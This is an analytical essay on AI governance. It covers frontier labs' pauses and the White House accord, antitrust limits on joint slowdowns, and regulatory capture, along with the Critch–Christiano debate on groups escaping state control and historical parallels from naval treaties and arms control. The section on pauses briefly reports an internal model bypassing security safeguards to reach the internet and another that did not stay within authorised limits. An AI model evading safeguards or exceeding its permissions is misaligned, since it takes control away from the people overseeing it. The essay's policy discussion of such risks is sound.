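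OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. The talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three were also working on an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told his staff that they would have to create it without relying on the American government to lead.

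### Pauses and a voluntary accord

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

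These decisions are better evidence of concern than the September statements, which required no sacrifice, because they delayed OpenAI's own products when no rival had promised to wait. But OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, as it had in July, so the pauses do not show that it would slow down for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The signatories included Meta, which had not joined the September consensus, and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Companies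 that disagreed about pace could all sign the accord because it covered how they supervised their work without limiting how fast they worked.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying it $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid about $200 million a year by a company has a reason not to upset it, and rivals would have to take that into account when reading its findings. The article also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. Part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

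Google kept releasing frontier models, including four in its Gemini 4 series from mid-October to 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Google broke no agreement, because Hassabis had only endorsed a direction. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down could reasonably have given more weight to the releases than to his post.

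### The statements of 30 November

Two months later, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

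Anthropic used the pause to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, as other work had during OpenAI's restrictions in August.

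Still, six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could have been expensive. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. A broker had also recommended the shares that day and MSCI had added the company to an index, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compared the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

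If a developer must wait a fixed time before using each new model to build the next, the wait slows progress more as AI speeds up development. Suppose building each model takes 90 days. A 14-day wait stretches each generation to 104 days and slows progress by 13%, while a 90-day wait halves the speed. If AI later shortens the building time to 30 days, the 14-day wait slows progress by 32% and the 90-day wait by 75%. With a 90-day wait, a developer could never produce more than about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. These figures overstate the effect if the developer can use its older models for the same research while it waits.

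Anthropic's waiting period gives people time to study a model before it helps build another, so it addresses human oversight more directly than a general slowdown would. But it doesn't ensure that they use the time well, and Anthropic can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. For the last, he preferred to bar companies from training or deploying models above a certain level of ability without suitable safeguards. A regulator would set the level.

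A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first test would concern whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and thought every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

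Altman and Brockman had sounded different in 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *governance of superintelligence* that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence and that even a global surveillance regime might not be enough. The later proposal offers no answer to this problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify who would check the limits, where the first limit would be, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

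OpenAI began publishing a sensitive measure of its progress called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers its perplexity to 2. A shared measure would help companies define a limit, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki conceded that figures from different companies are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore respect a limit on perplexity while making its systems much more capable in other ways.

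### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down alone does not break the act, but the same slowdown may become illegal if rivals agree to it. Yet a developer worried about its competitors needs assurance that they will slow down too.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as most deals between rivals to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation. Under a federal law on joint research and production, courts generally judge joint projects by the rule of reason. The law also limits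 the damages for projects that the participants have reported to the government, but it does not make an otherwise illegal agreement lawful.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. It added that many products can cause serious harm, and that an exception for dangerous ones would amount to repealing antitrust law.

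AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument. They could more easily defend a common method of testing models, which could help customers judge products and need not stop anyone from improving them. The legal risk is therefore probably greatest for the agreements that would do most to end a race. Courts also do not normally enforce illegal contracts, so companies that made such a deal would lose their main advantage over states.

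Developers also have little official guidance. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article by aicentral. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed, mainly through the public statements of 12 September, to slow down, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. As Huamani reports, the plaintiffs accept that each company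 may slow down by itself, but call a joint slowdown a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed on something, and there is little public evidence that they did. Altman promised to match Anthropic's evaluators but did not promise to match its pace, and Google later released four models. The companies might have gone further in private talks. They had not answered the allegations when the case was reported, and no later ruling is known. Even a weak lawsuit can make lawyers cautious about what their clients say to competitors.

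Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and Lehane later said the same about the company's talks with its rivals. OpenAI seems to have been less sure about slowing development jointly. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of its report, adds that the company asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

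Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited antitrust exemption, which Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added to the annual defence bill. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. As described, it would not protect an agreement on the pace of AI development. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies oppose wider exemptions because they fear these would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

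### Whether the companies want protection from competition

The same fear motivates accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's essay in September 2026, he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was another attempt at capture or "an election-season psyop".

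Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects on economic grounds. A company that adopts an expensive safeguard alone falls behind, but if the state then imposes it on everyone, the company is no longer at a disadvantage and smaller rivals may struggle to pay. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between those who support a rule on moral grounds and those who profit from it "Bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gain from bans on selling alcohol. Il Foglio thinks Anthropic plays both roles.

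The leading developers would have other reasons to welcome a slowdown. Each new generation of models costs much more than the last, so a slower race would save them a lot of money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself.

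The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that capture works this way. As UA.News summarises his argument, industries usually capture regulators over years and mostly out of public view. But AI regulation has become publicly debated, most of the public is wary of the industry, and business loses power over an issue as that issue becomes more politically important.

An episode in October offers some support for both sides. Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft bill in Congress, but after someone leaked the text, one of its lobbyists had to promise publicly to revise it. Tabarrok's argument is weaker for decisions that attract less attention. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to set the threshold. That choice would determine whether start-ups and developers of open models have to comply, and companies might influence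 it long after the public had lost interest.

By November, Anthropic had at least partly met Sacks's challenge. Without waiting for a law, it had delayed its own model and stopped releasing others. A company might accept such losses to win lasting protection from competitors, so the delay does not show what its leaders want. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues sincerely believe in the danger, but they could still propose rules that suit them. The charge of self-interest is a good reason to examine who writes the rules and whom they cover, but it has little bearing on whether the race is dangerous.

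### Where bargaining failed and where it worked

The companies came closest to cooperating on giving evaluators access. Anthropic moved first, and OpenAI promised to match it the same day, without negotiations or a contract. Amodei thinks this happens often. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He has an interest in believing this, but what happened with evaluators fits his account. Evaluators slow a company down only slightly, and outsiders can see whether it has let them in.

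The companies did worse at sharing information, which should also have required fairly little sacrifice. At the end of November, OpenAI complained that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind since the summer, and believed the law allowed them to cooperate on safety. All three could have benefited from comparing their standards. Unless they had made progress privately, this looks like a bargaining failure.

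The case for an agreement on pace is less clear. OpenAI paused in September, and Anthropic delayed its work from November to January. If they had stopped at the same time, neither would have lost ground to the other. Because they acted separately, each had a reason to keep its delay short, since its rival might keep going. But even if they had paused together, both would have lost ground to Google, and nobody knows whether Google would have accepted a limit. A joint pause might also have been illegal, and the companies had no agreed way to measure one.

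If the law forbade the only limit the four companies could have agreed on, they did not miss a workable agreement. Congress could make such an agreement possible by granting an exemption, or make it unnecessary by imposing the same limit on every developer. Even the subscribers suing the companies do not object to them asking Congress to act.

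## Groups inside a state that its leaders fail to restrain

Congress could limit the pace of AI development for every American company, and two governments could promise each other to impose such limits at home. Both remedies depend on leaders being able to restrain an industry when they want to. Critch's answer to Christiano about subcultures gives a reason to doubt that they can.

### Critch's argument

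The argument concerns a subculture, such as an industry or a military faction, and has six steps:

1. Two powers, A and B, have AI that can transform their economies, and both want to preserve human values and control.
2. In A, a subculture forms that cares more about efficient business than about human values. Its AI systems do what its members want.
3. The group changes things too gradually to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate it.
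4. Its ideas come to dominate public debate in A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B.
5. A begins to dominate or threaten B. By then, A's leaders have little power to suppress the group.
6. B lets a similar subculture grow in order to keep up. Both countries gradually hand power to people who do not care whether humanity survives, and eventually those people lose control as well.

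The machines in this case obey their owners, and the danger comes from what the owners want. In the production web, by contrast, Christiano could blame machines that no longer served their owners. Better methods for making AI trustworthy would not change what the owners want, although Shulman replied that honest AI advisers would warn governments in time.

The argument works only if the group gains enough to change the balance between two countries, yet grows quietly enough to escape their leaders' attention for years. Christiano doubted that the group would gain that much.

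### Would such a group outgrow everyone else?

People who care about human welfare can also save most of their income, buy shares in automated companies and later spend the proceeds on things they value. Christiano thought their share of the economy would shrink only because they would spend a little more than others in the meantime. In his example, the average person saves 99% of their income and he saves 95%. He wrote that his share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

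If wealth grows in proportion to saving, his share falls less. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, his wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 raised to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, leaving him with 0.69 of his original share. The correction strengthens his point because he loses less than he thought.

But the example assumes that everyone saves nearly everything, and Christiano put the actual global savings rate at about 25%. At that rate, his wealth would grow only about tenfold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, so his share would shrink to about a thousandth of its original size. He answers that living well soon takes only a small part of a growing income. Someone who spends 75% of their income today could spend the same amount out of an income 15 times as large and save 95%. Looking after people therefore takes the largest share of income before the economy has grown much.

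That early period worried Critch. He agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but expected groups that ignored human values to gain an early advantage in speed. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that has dropped more human review grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 25%. The faster economy is 1.5 times as large after ten years and seven times as large after fifty. If the slower economy grew by 29% instead, it would take fifty years to fall as far behind as it does in ten years at 25%.

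However, dropping review may not produce a lasting difference in growth. If it makes firms 25% more productive once, their economy becomes 1.25 times as large as its rival's and stays there. The gap keeps widening only if the time saved also speeds up further improvements, as it might when AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems.

Governments watch growth closely, so they would also notice a five-point lead within a year or two, but they would probably welcome it. No official statistic records how much human review a country has given up, so leaders could see the extra growth for years without seeing how much review they had lost. They are more likely to miss the danger this way than by failing to notice the group at all.

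Christiano also pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from savers to everyone else than savers gain from small differences in saving. In the example, a yearly tax of about 4% on the faster group's wealth would cancel its five-point lead. A government could fairly easily contain such a group within its borders. But the tax would also reduce the country's lead over its rival, so its leaders have a reason not to impose it.

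Critch replied that people who did not share the group's aims would still help it grow. Those who want more influence will often find it easiest to invest in the group's companies or copy their methods. A pension fund might buy shares in the most automated firms because they earn the most, even if its members would like everyone to slow down. Christiano accepted that this would strengthen a group already in the lead, but still asked how it got there. The best answer available is that the group had an advantage in speed, but this answer holds only if that advantage compounds.

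### Would rival industries help one another?

Critch thought that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than the two governments did, and would eventually overwhelm both governments. He drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups whose members share values coordinate more easily.

Christiano tested this on hypothetical widget makers in the United States and China. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms for free would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firm that gave them away. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. They could, but they would have to negotiate that deal as any other firms would, and a shared commitment to production would not make either willing to lose money.

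Critch's argument doesn't require this cooperation. B copies A for fear of falling behind, which can happen even if the two industries never exchange anything. The industries can also help each other politically while remaining rivals. When an American company warns Congress that new rules would let China win, each Chinese advance makes the warning more persuasive. Chinese companies can use American advances in the same way.

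### When leaders do not notice, cannot act or do not want to

A government may fail to restrain a group because it has not noticed the danger, lacks the power to act, or does not want to. These obstacles need different remedies. Compulsory reporting would help officials who do not know what companies are doing, but it would not change the minds of officials who know and approve.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and takes its draft treaty as his model of restraint. He asks which developments would make such a treaty harder to carry out, and how easily governments could reverse them:

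| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| Society comes to depend on AI | With difficulty |
| AI chips spread too widely to track | With difficulty |
| Someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

These ratings are judgements and are not based on measurements. Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell when a system could develop dangerous successors by itself. Without more information from developers, officials might not know about a dangerous model before a company released it. He therefore recommends acting early.

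Dependence on AI makes restraint harder, because companies and armies reorganise around the technology and investors fund data centres on the assumption that it will keep improving. Barnett also expects AI companies to become more powerful and to lobby against restraint, partly because people who believe in the benefits of advanced AI are more likely to end up running them. The companies could use their systems to influence the public, and he cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

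In his account, dependence and company influence make each other worse. This casts some doubt on his view that governments could reverse the influence, because a government can stand up to a company more easily when it has another supplier or can manage without the product.

Barnett proposes to address dependence on AI by letting people keep using existing systems while governments stop the development of more powerful ones. That would preserve most of what people had come to rely on, but it would do little to restore human review, because people may no longer check the systems already in use. A hospital or bank that had dismissed its reviewers could keep its AI under this plan, but it would still have to slow down and hire people to regain oversight.

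Leaders may also decline to act because the public likes the results. AI could take over dangerous jobs, help cure diseases or become people's companions, although job losses and misuse could turn voters against it. If voters understand what they are giving up and still want faster AI, a government that does what they ask has not failed to restrain anyone. Critch's argument applies when leaders want to keep control and cannot, or when nobody has told the public what it is losing.

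### Deals that must also succeed at home

Leaders who want to restrain AI jointly have to bargain both with each other and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game for this reason. He called the agreements that would win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, for example, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

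A leader may need support that doesn't involve a vote. If a government promises lenders that it will cut spending and trade unions refuse to cooperate, the agreement fails at home. An AI company or an army could likewise defeat a limit on AI by ignoring it.

Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases in which a leader cannot keep a promise, as opposed to choosing to break it. Prime Minister Sato of Japan, for instance, could not deliver what he had promised President Nixon in a dispute over textiles. The threat of a renewed race cannot deter a violation that a leader is powerless to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that some domestic group breaks an AI limit against its leader's wishes. If both sides respond to any violation by permanently resuming the race, the agreement has only about a 30% chance of lasting five years.

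Both sides would do better if they forgave violations that the other side's leaders did not want. But a government that cheats on purpose has reason to claim that it lost control of someone, and governments are poor judges of each other's domestic politics. In Putnam's main example, the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, negotiators were usually wrong about the politics of the other countries.

The domestic groups with the most at stake usually press hardest and have the most influence over whether an agreement survives. A limit could cost an AI developer billions of dollars, while the benefits of human oversight are spread over everyone, so few people would make oversight their main concern.

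A divided country can sometimes accept more kinds of agreement than a united one. Putnam gives a numerical example that can be adapted to AI. Suppose a leader could sign either a cap on computing power or a rule requiring human approval of certain actions. Among the people whose support he needs, 45% want the cap and would reject the approval rule, 45% want the approval rule and would reject the cap, and 10% would accept either. Each agreement then has 55% support. If 90% would accept only the cap, the leader could not sign anything else. In the United States, 55% support would still be too little for a treaty, because 34 of the 100 senators can block one.

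Leaders can also win over opponents by adding something to the deal. At Bonn, President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, which faced strong domestic opposition. Germany and Japan promised measures to raise their growth, which would help American exporters and so attract support that Carter could not have won by bargaining only at home. A limit on AI might similarly gain support if each country also gave the other's companies better access to its market. The offer would have to appeal to undecided groups, since a benefit for committed supporters would not change the result.

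### The Japanese navy and the naval treaties

Between the world wars, Japan's leaders wanted an arms agreement that a faction of its military opposed. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō supported the treaty over the objections of Katō Kanji, his delegation's senior naval expert. The navy then split into two factions. The encyclopedia article *Treaty Faction* explains that the treaty's supporters thought Japan could not afford an arms race with the Western powers. The opposing Fleet Faction, led by Katō Kanji, wanted larger ships and thought the limits endangered the country.

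The Washington Treaty's supporters were stronger than its opponents throughout the 1920s and had the civilian government behind them. But Katō Tomosaburō, who had the standing to overrule the opponents, died in 1923. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace the growing opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy. Opposition was strongest on the Naval General Staff, which drew up war plans.

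The conflict became public over a second treaty, which Japan signed in London on 22 April 1930. Japan accepted 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers and about 70% in smaller warships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, had apparently accepted the compromise earlier, but he tried to appeal to the Emperor to block it. The navy then claimed that signing the treaty had violated the Emperor's right of supreme command. If so, the cabinet could not limit the fleet without the general staff's consent. Putnam uses the case to show that groups with no democratic mandate can influence whether a treaty survives.

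The leadership was divided as well. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* shows Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, his foreign minister and the navy minister supporting the treaty. The two most senior officers of the general staff and Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the hero of the war with Russia, opposed it. Leaders of the main opposition party also attacked the government over the treaty.

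Hamaguchi won, and Japan ratified the treaty that October. To get the navy's cooperation, the cabinet had promised money for other forces, "economic and other circumstances permitting". The navy asked for 500 million yen and refused to accept less than 378 million, while the government was trying to cut spending. Katō Kanji left the general staff but received a seat on the Supreme Military Council, where he could still influence policy. Forcing him out of active service would have left him freer to speak in public.

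In November 1930, a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died the following year. In September 1931, army officers staged an explosion in Manchuria and used it as a pretext to seize the region without the cabinet's approval. Naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932, although he had criticized the London treaty.

*Return to great power competition* describes how the navy's factions, which had first argued through friendly journalists, also lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the events in Manchuria. From mid-1933 the navy tried to regain control by addressing the public directly. A new navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement. Japan formally renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO. The prime minister at the time was Okada Keisuke, an admiral who had supported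 the London treaty four years earlier.

This matches part of Critch's argument. A faction became too strong for the leaders to restrain, and a man who had once defended the limits headed the government that abandoned them. But the leaders had known about the opposition for years and fought it in public. The Fleet Faction also gained from a disputed reading of the constitution, political violence and the public mood after Manchuria, rather than by making Japan richer. The case is good evidence that leaders who understand a danger may be unable to act, but it offers little evidence on whether a group could grow powerful without their noticing.

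A modern army could make a similar claim about AI. If its commanders alone could decide how much human approval a weapon needed, a civilian leader who promised to keep people in control would have little power to keep that promise.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade starting a pregnancy with edited embryos. Officials ordered an investigation once the news was public, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

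The government found out too late to prevent the births, but it was then able and willing to act. No industry backed He Jiankui, and the country did not depend on his work. His experiment embarrassed China without giving it any advantage, so the government had little to lose by punishing him.

A government might find it easy to punish a small AI laboratory that secretly broke a rule, if the laboratory's work had little value. It would find it much harder to punish a leading developer whose systems ran the country's factories and helped defend it. Prison can deter people from repeating an offence, but it does not undo what they have already done. The twins and a third child from the same project will live with their genetic edits for the rest of their lives.

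### The United States

The American federal government has mostly not wanted to regulate AI. Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London, judges that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI companies through international agreements, because it can regulate them at home if it chooses. For now, it prefers to shield them from regulation. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 left this policy largely in place.

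In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the president and the defence secretary pushed to remove limits, while the company tried to keep them. This is nearly the reverse of Critch's scenario, in which leaders want human control and a group beneath them undermines it.

Some US states want to regulate AI. California's law on frontier AI, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure restricting state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

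An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one. This is called pre-emption. Strict federal rules on AI oversight would protect people in states that have none, but weak rules would prevent California's government from acting on a danger it knew about and wanted to address.

AI companies and their investors are also spending on elections. Barnett cites the political fund Leading the Future as an example of lobbying against regulation. It began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

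The industry therefore includes groups with different aims. Brockman himself later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The donations show that people in the industry care a great deal about who writes the rules, but they do not show that the money has secured the rules the donors want. The Senate vote suggests that politicians can still reject what the industry's allies want when the issue attracts enough attention.

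An administration that wanted to regulate would also have to build the ability to do so. Chatham House says that regulators generally lack the computing power, technical staff and legal authority to test companies' models independently. It notes that the £100 million Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years was less than major AI companies spend in a week. Such a government depends on developers to tell it what their systems can do, so even leaders willing to act may not know when they need to.

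### China

China's leaders have shown that they can restrain powerful companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. China also has more national rules on AI than the United States. Since 2023, companies have had to meet content and security requirements before offering many generative AI services to the public. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for stronger ethical rules and closer monitoring of AI risks.

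The 2023 rules do not cover systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore let AI agents do more of its research with little human review without breaking those rules. Officials might not notice this, or might not object if they did.

Chinese cities and provinces add to the pressure by competing to attract AI companies with subsidies, including vouchers for computing time. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping questioned whether every province had to develop the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about wasted investment rather than human oversight.

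A month later, the central government set adoption targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar products of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A mayor who hurries local firms into using agents is therefore helping to carry out national policy. If human review declines as a result, the leadership will have encouraged the decline, perhaps without intending to. Putnam's advice to treat "the state" as a plural noun applies here, because the officials who want growth and those who worry about safety belong to the same government.

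Open models would be harder to control. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Beijing could forbid further releases and punish a company that disobeyed, as it punished He Jiankui, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous, so Chinese leaders still have time to decide what companies may release, but they would have to do so before a dangerous model appeared.

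An agreement with the United States would make these weaknesses an international problem. Chatham House says that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If a Chinese company broke a limit, American officials would have to judge without such inspections whether Beijing had been unable to stop it or had chosen not to. Putnam notes that a dictatorship finds it harder than a democracy to claim convincingly that domestic pressure limits its choices. After watching Beijing halt Ant Group's share sale in a day, American officials would probably assume that it had allowed the violation, even if it had lost control.

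## What arms control shows

For more than a century, governments have tried to limit one another's weapons by agreement. States that wanted to keep people in control of AI would probably use similar methods and meet similar obstacles. The record is uneven. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Much of this variation comes from differences between the technologies.

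### Which technologies states manage to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare military technologies on two scales. One is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how much inspectors need to see. A satellite can identify a missile submarine in port, but inspectors have to enter the building, and perhaps take samples, to find out whether a fermentation tank is producing vaccine or anthrax.

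The other scale is how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else inspectors will see while they look. A country that enriches uranium at three plants can open them without revealing much about its other industries. If nearly every factory and army unit used the technology, inspectors would have to see nearly everything. Some simplified examples show how the scales combine:

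| | Found at a few sites | Found throughout the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: rivals can count them from a distance | Tanks: inspectors can count finished tanks and ignore the factories |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must go inside, but see little else | Aircraft between the wars: inspectors would have had to enter factories across the country |

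Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections may reveal too much. This problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used in both the military and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe find that states are least likely to reach agreements on such technologies.

A general limit on AI autonomy belongs in that corner. The same model can write software for a bank or pick targets for an army, and nobody can tell from outside whether a person approves its actions. Narrower limits would be easier. A cap on the largest training runs would apply to a much smaller number of big data centres, and a rule about launching nuclear weapons would apply to a single chain of command. But no state would let a rival inspect its nuclear command system, however small that system is. The second scale measures how much inspectors would see, but a state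 may care more about how secret that information is.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts to limit weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that states are more willing to accept limits on a weapon that seems horrible and has little military value. Limits are more feasible when the rule is clear, when states can comply with it and check that others do, and when few countries have to take part.

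The Second World War shows why limits on weapons need to be clear. The armies in Europe held large stocks of poison gas but did not fight with it, partly because each expected retaliation and any use at all would have broken the limit. Restraint in bombing cities was harder to define, since cities contained factories and docks. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and within weeks Germany was bombing London deliberately.

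A limit on AI autonomy does badly on most of these conditions. Commanders value the speed that autonomy gives them, governments have not agreed on what human control means, and many countries can build autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features, its behaviour or the computing power used to train AI. A rule that autonomous drones must be small and have a short range would be easier to check than a rule about who approves their attacks, but it would not require a human to approve them.

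### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. The offer began with a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, an American diplomat, and a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal. They reasoned that inspectors might never be sure what a nation's plants were for, because uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors could all serve either power stations or bombs. They therefore proposed that an international authority should own or run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, so inspectors would not need to work out its purpose.

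The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added a provision for swift punishment of violators, which no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the veto would remain.

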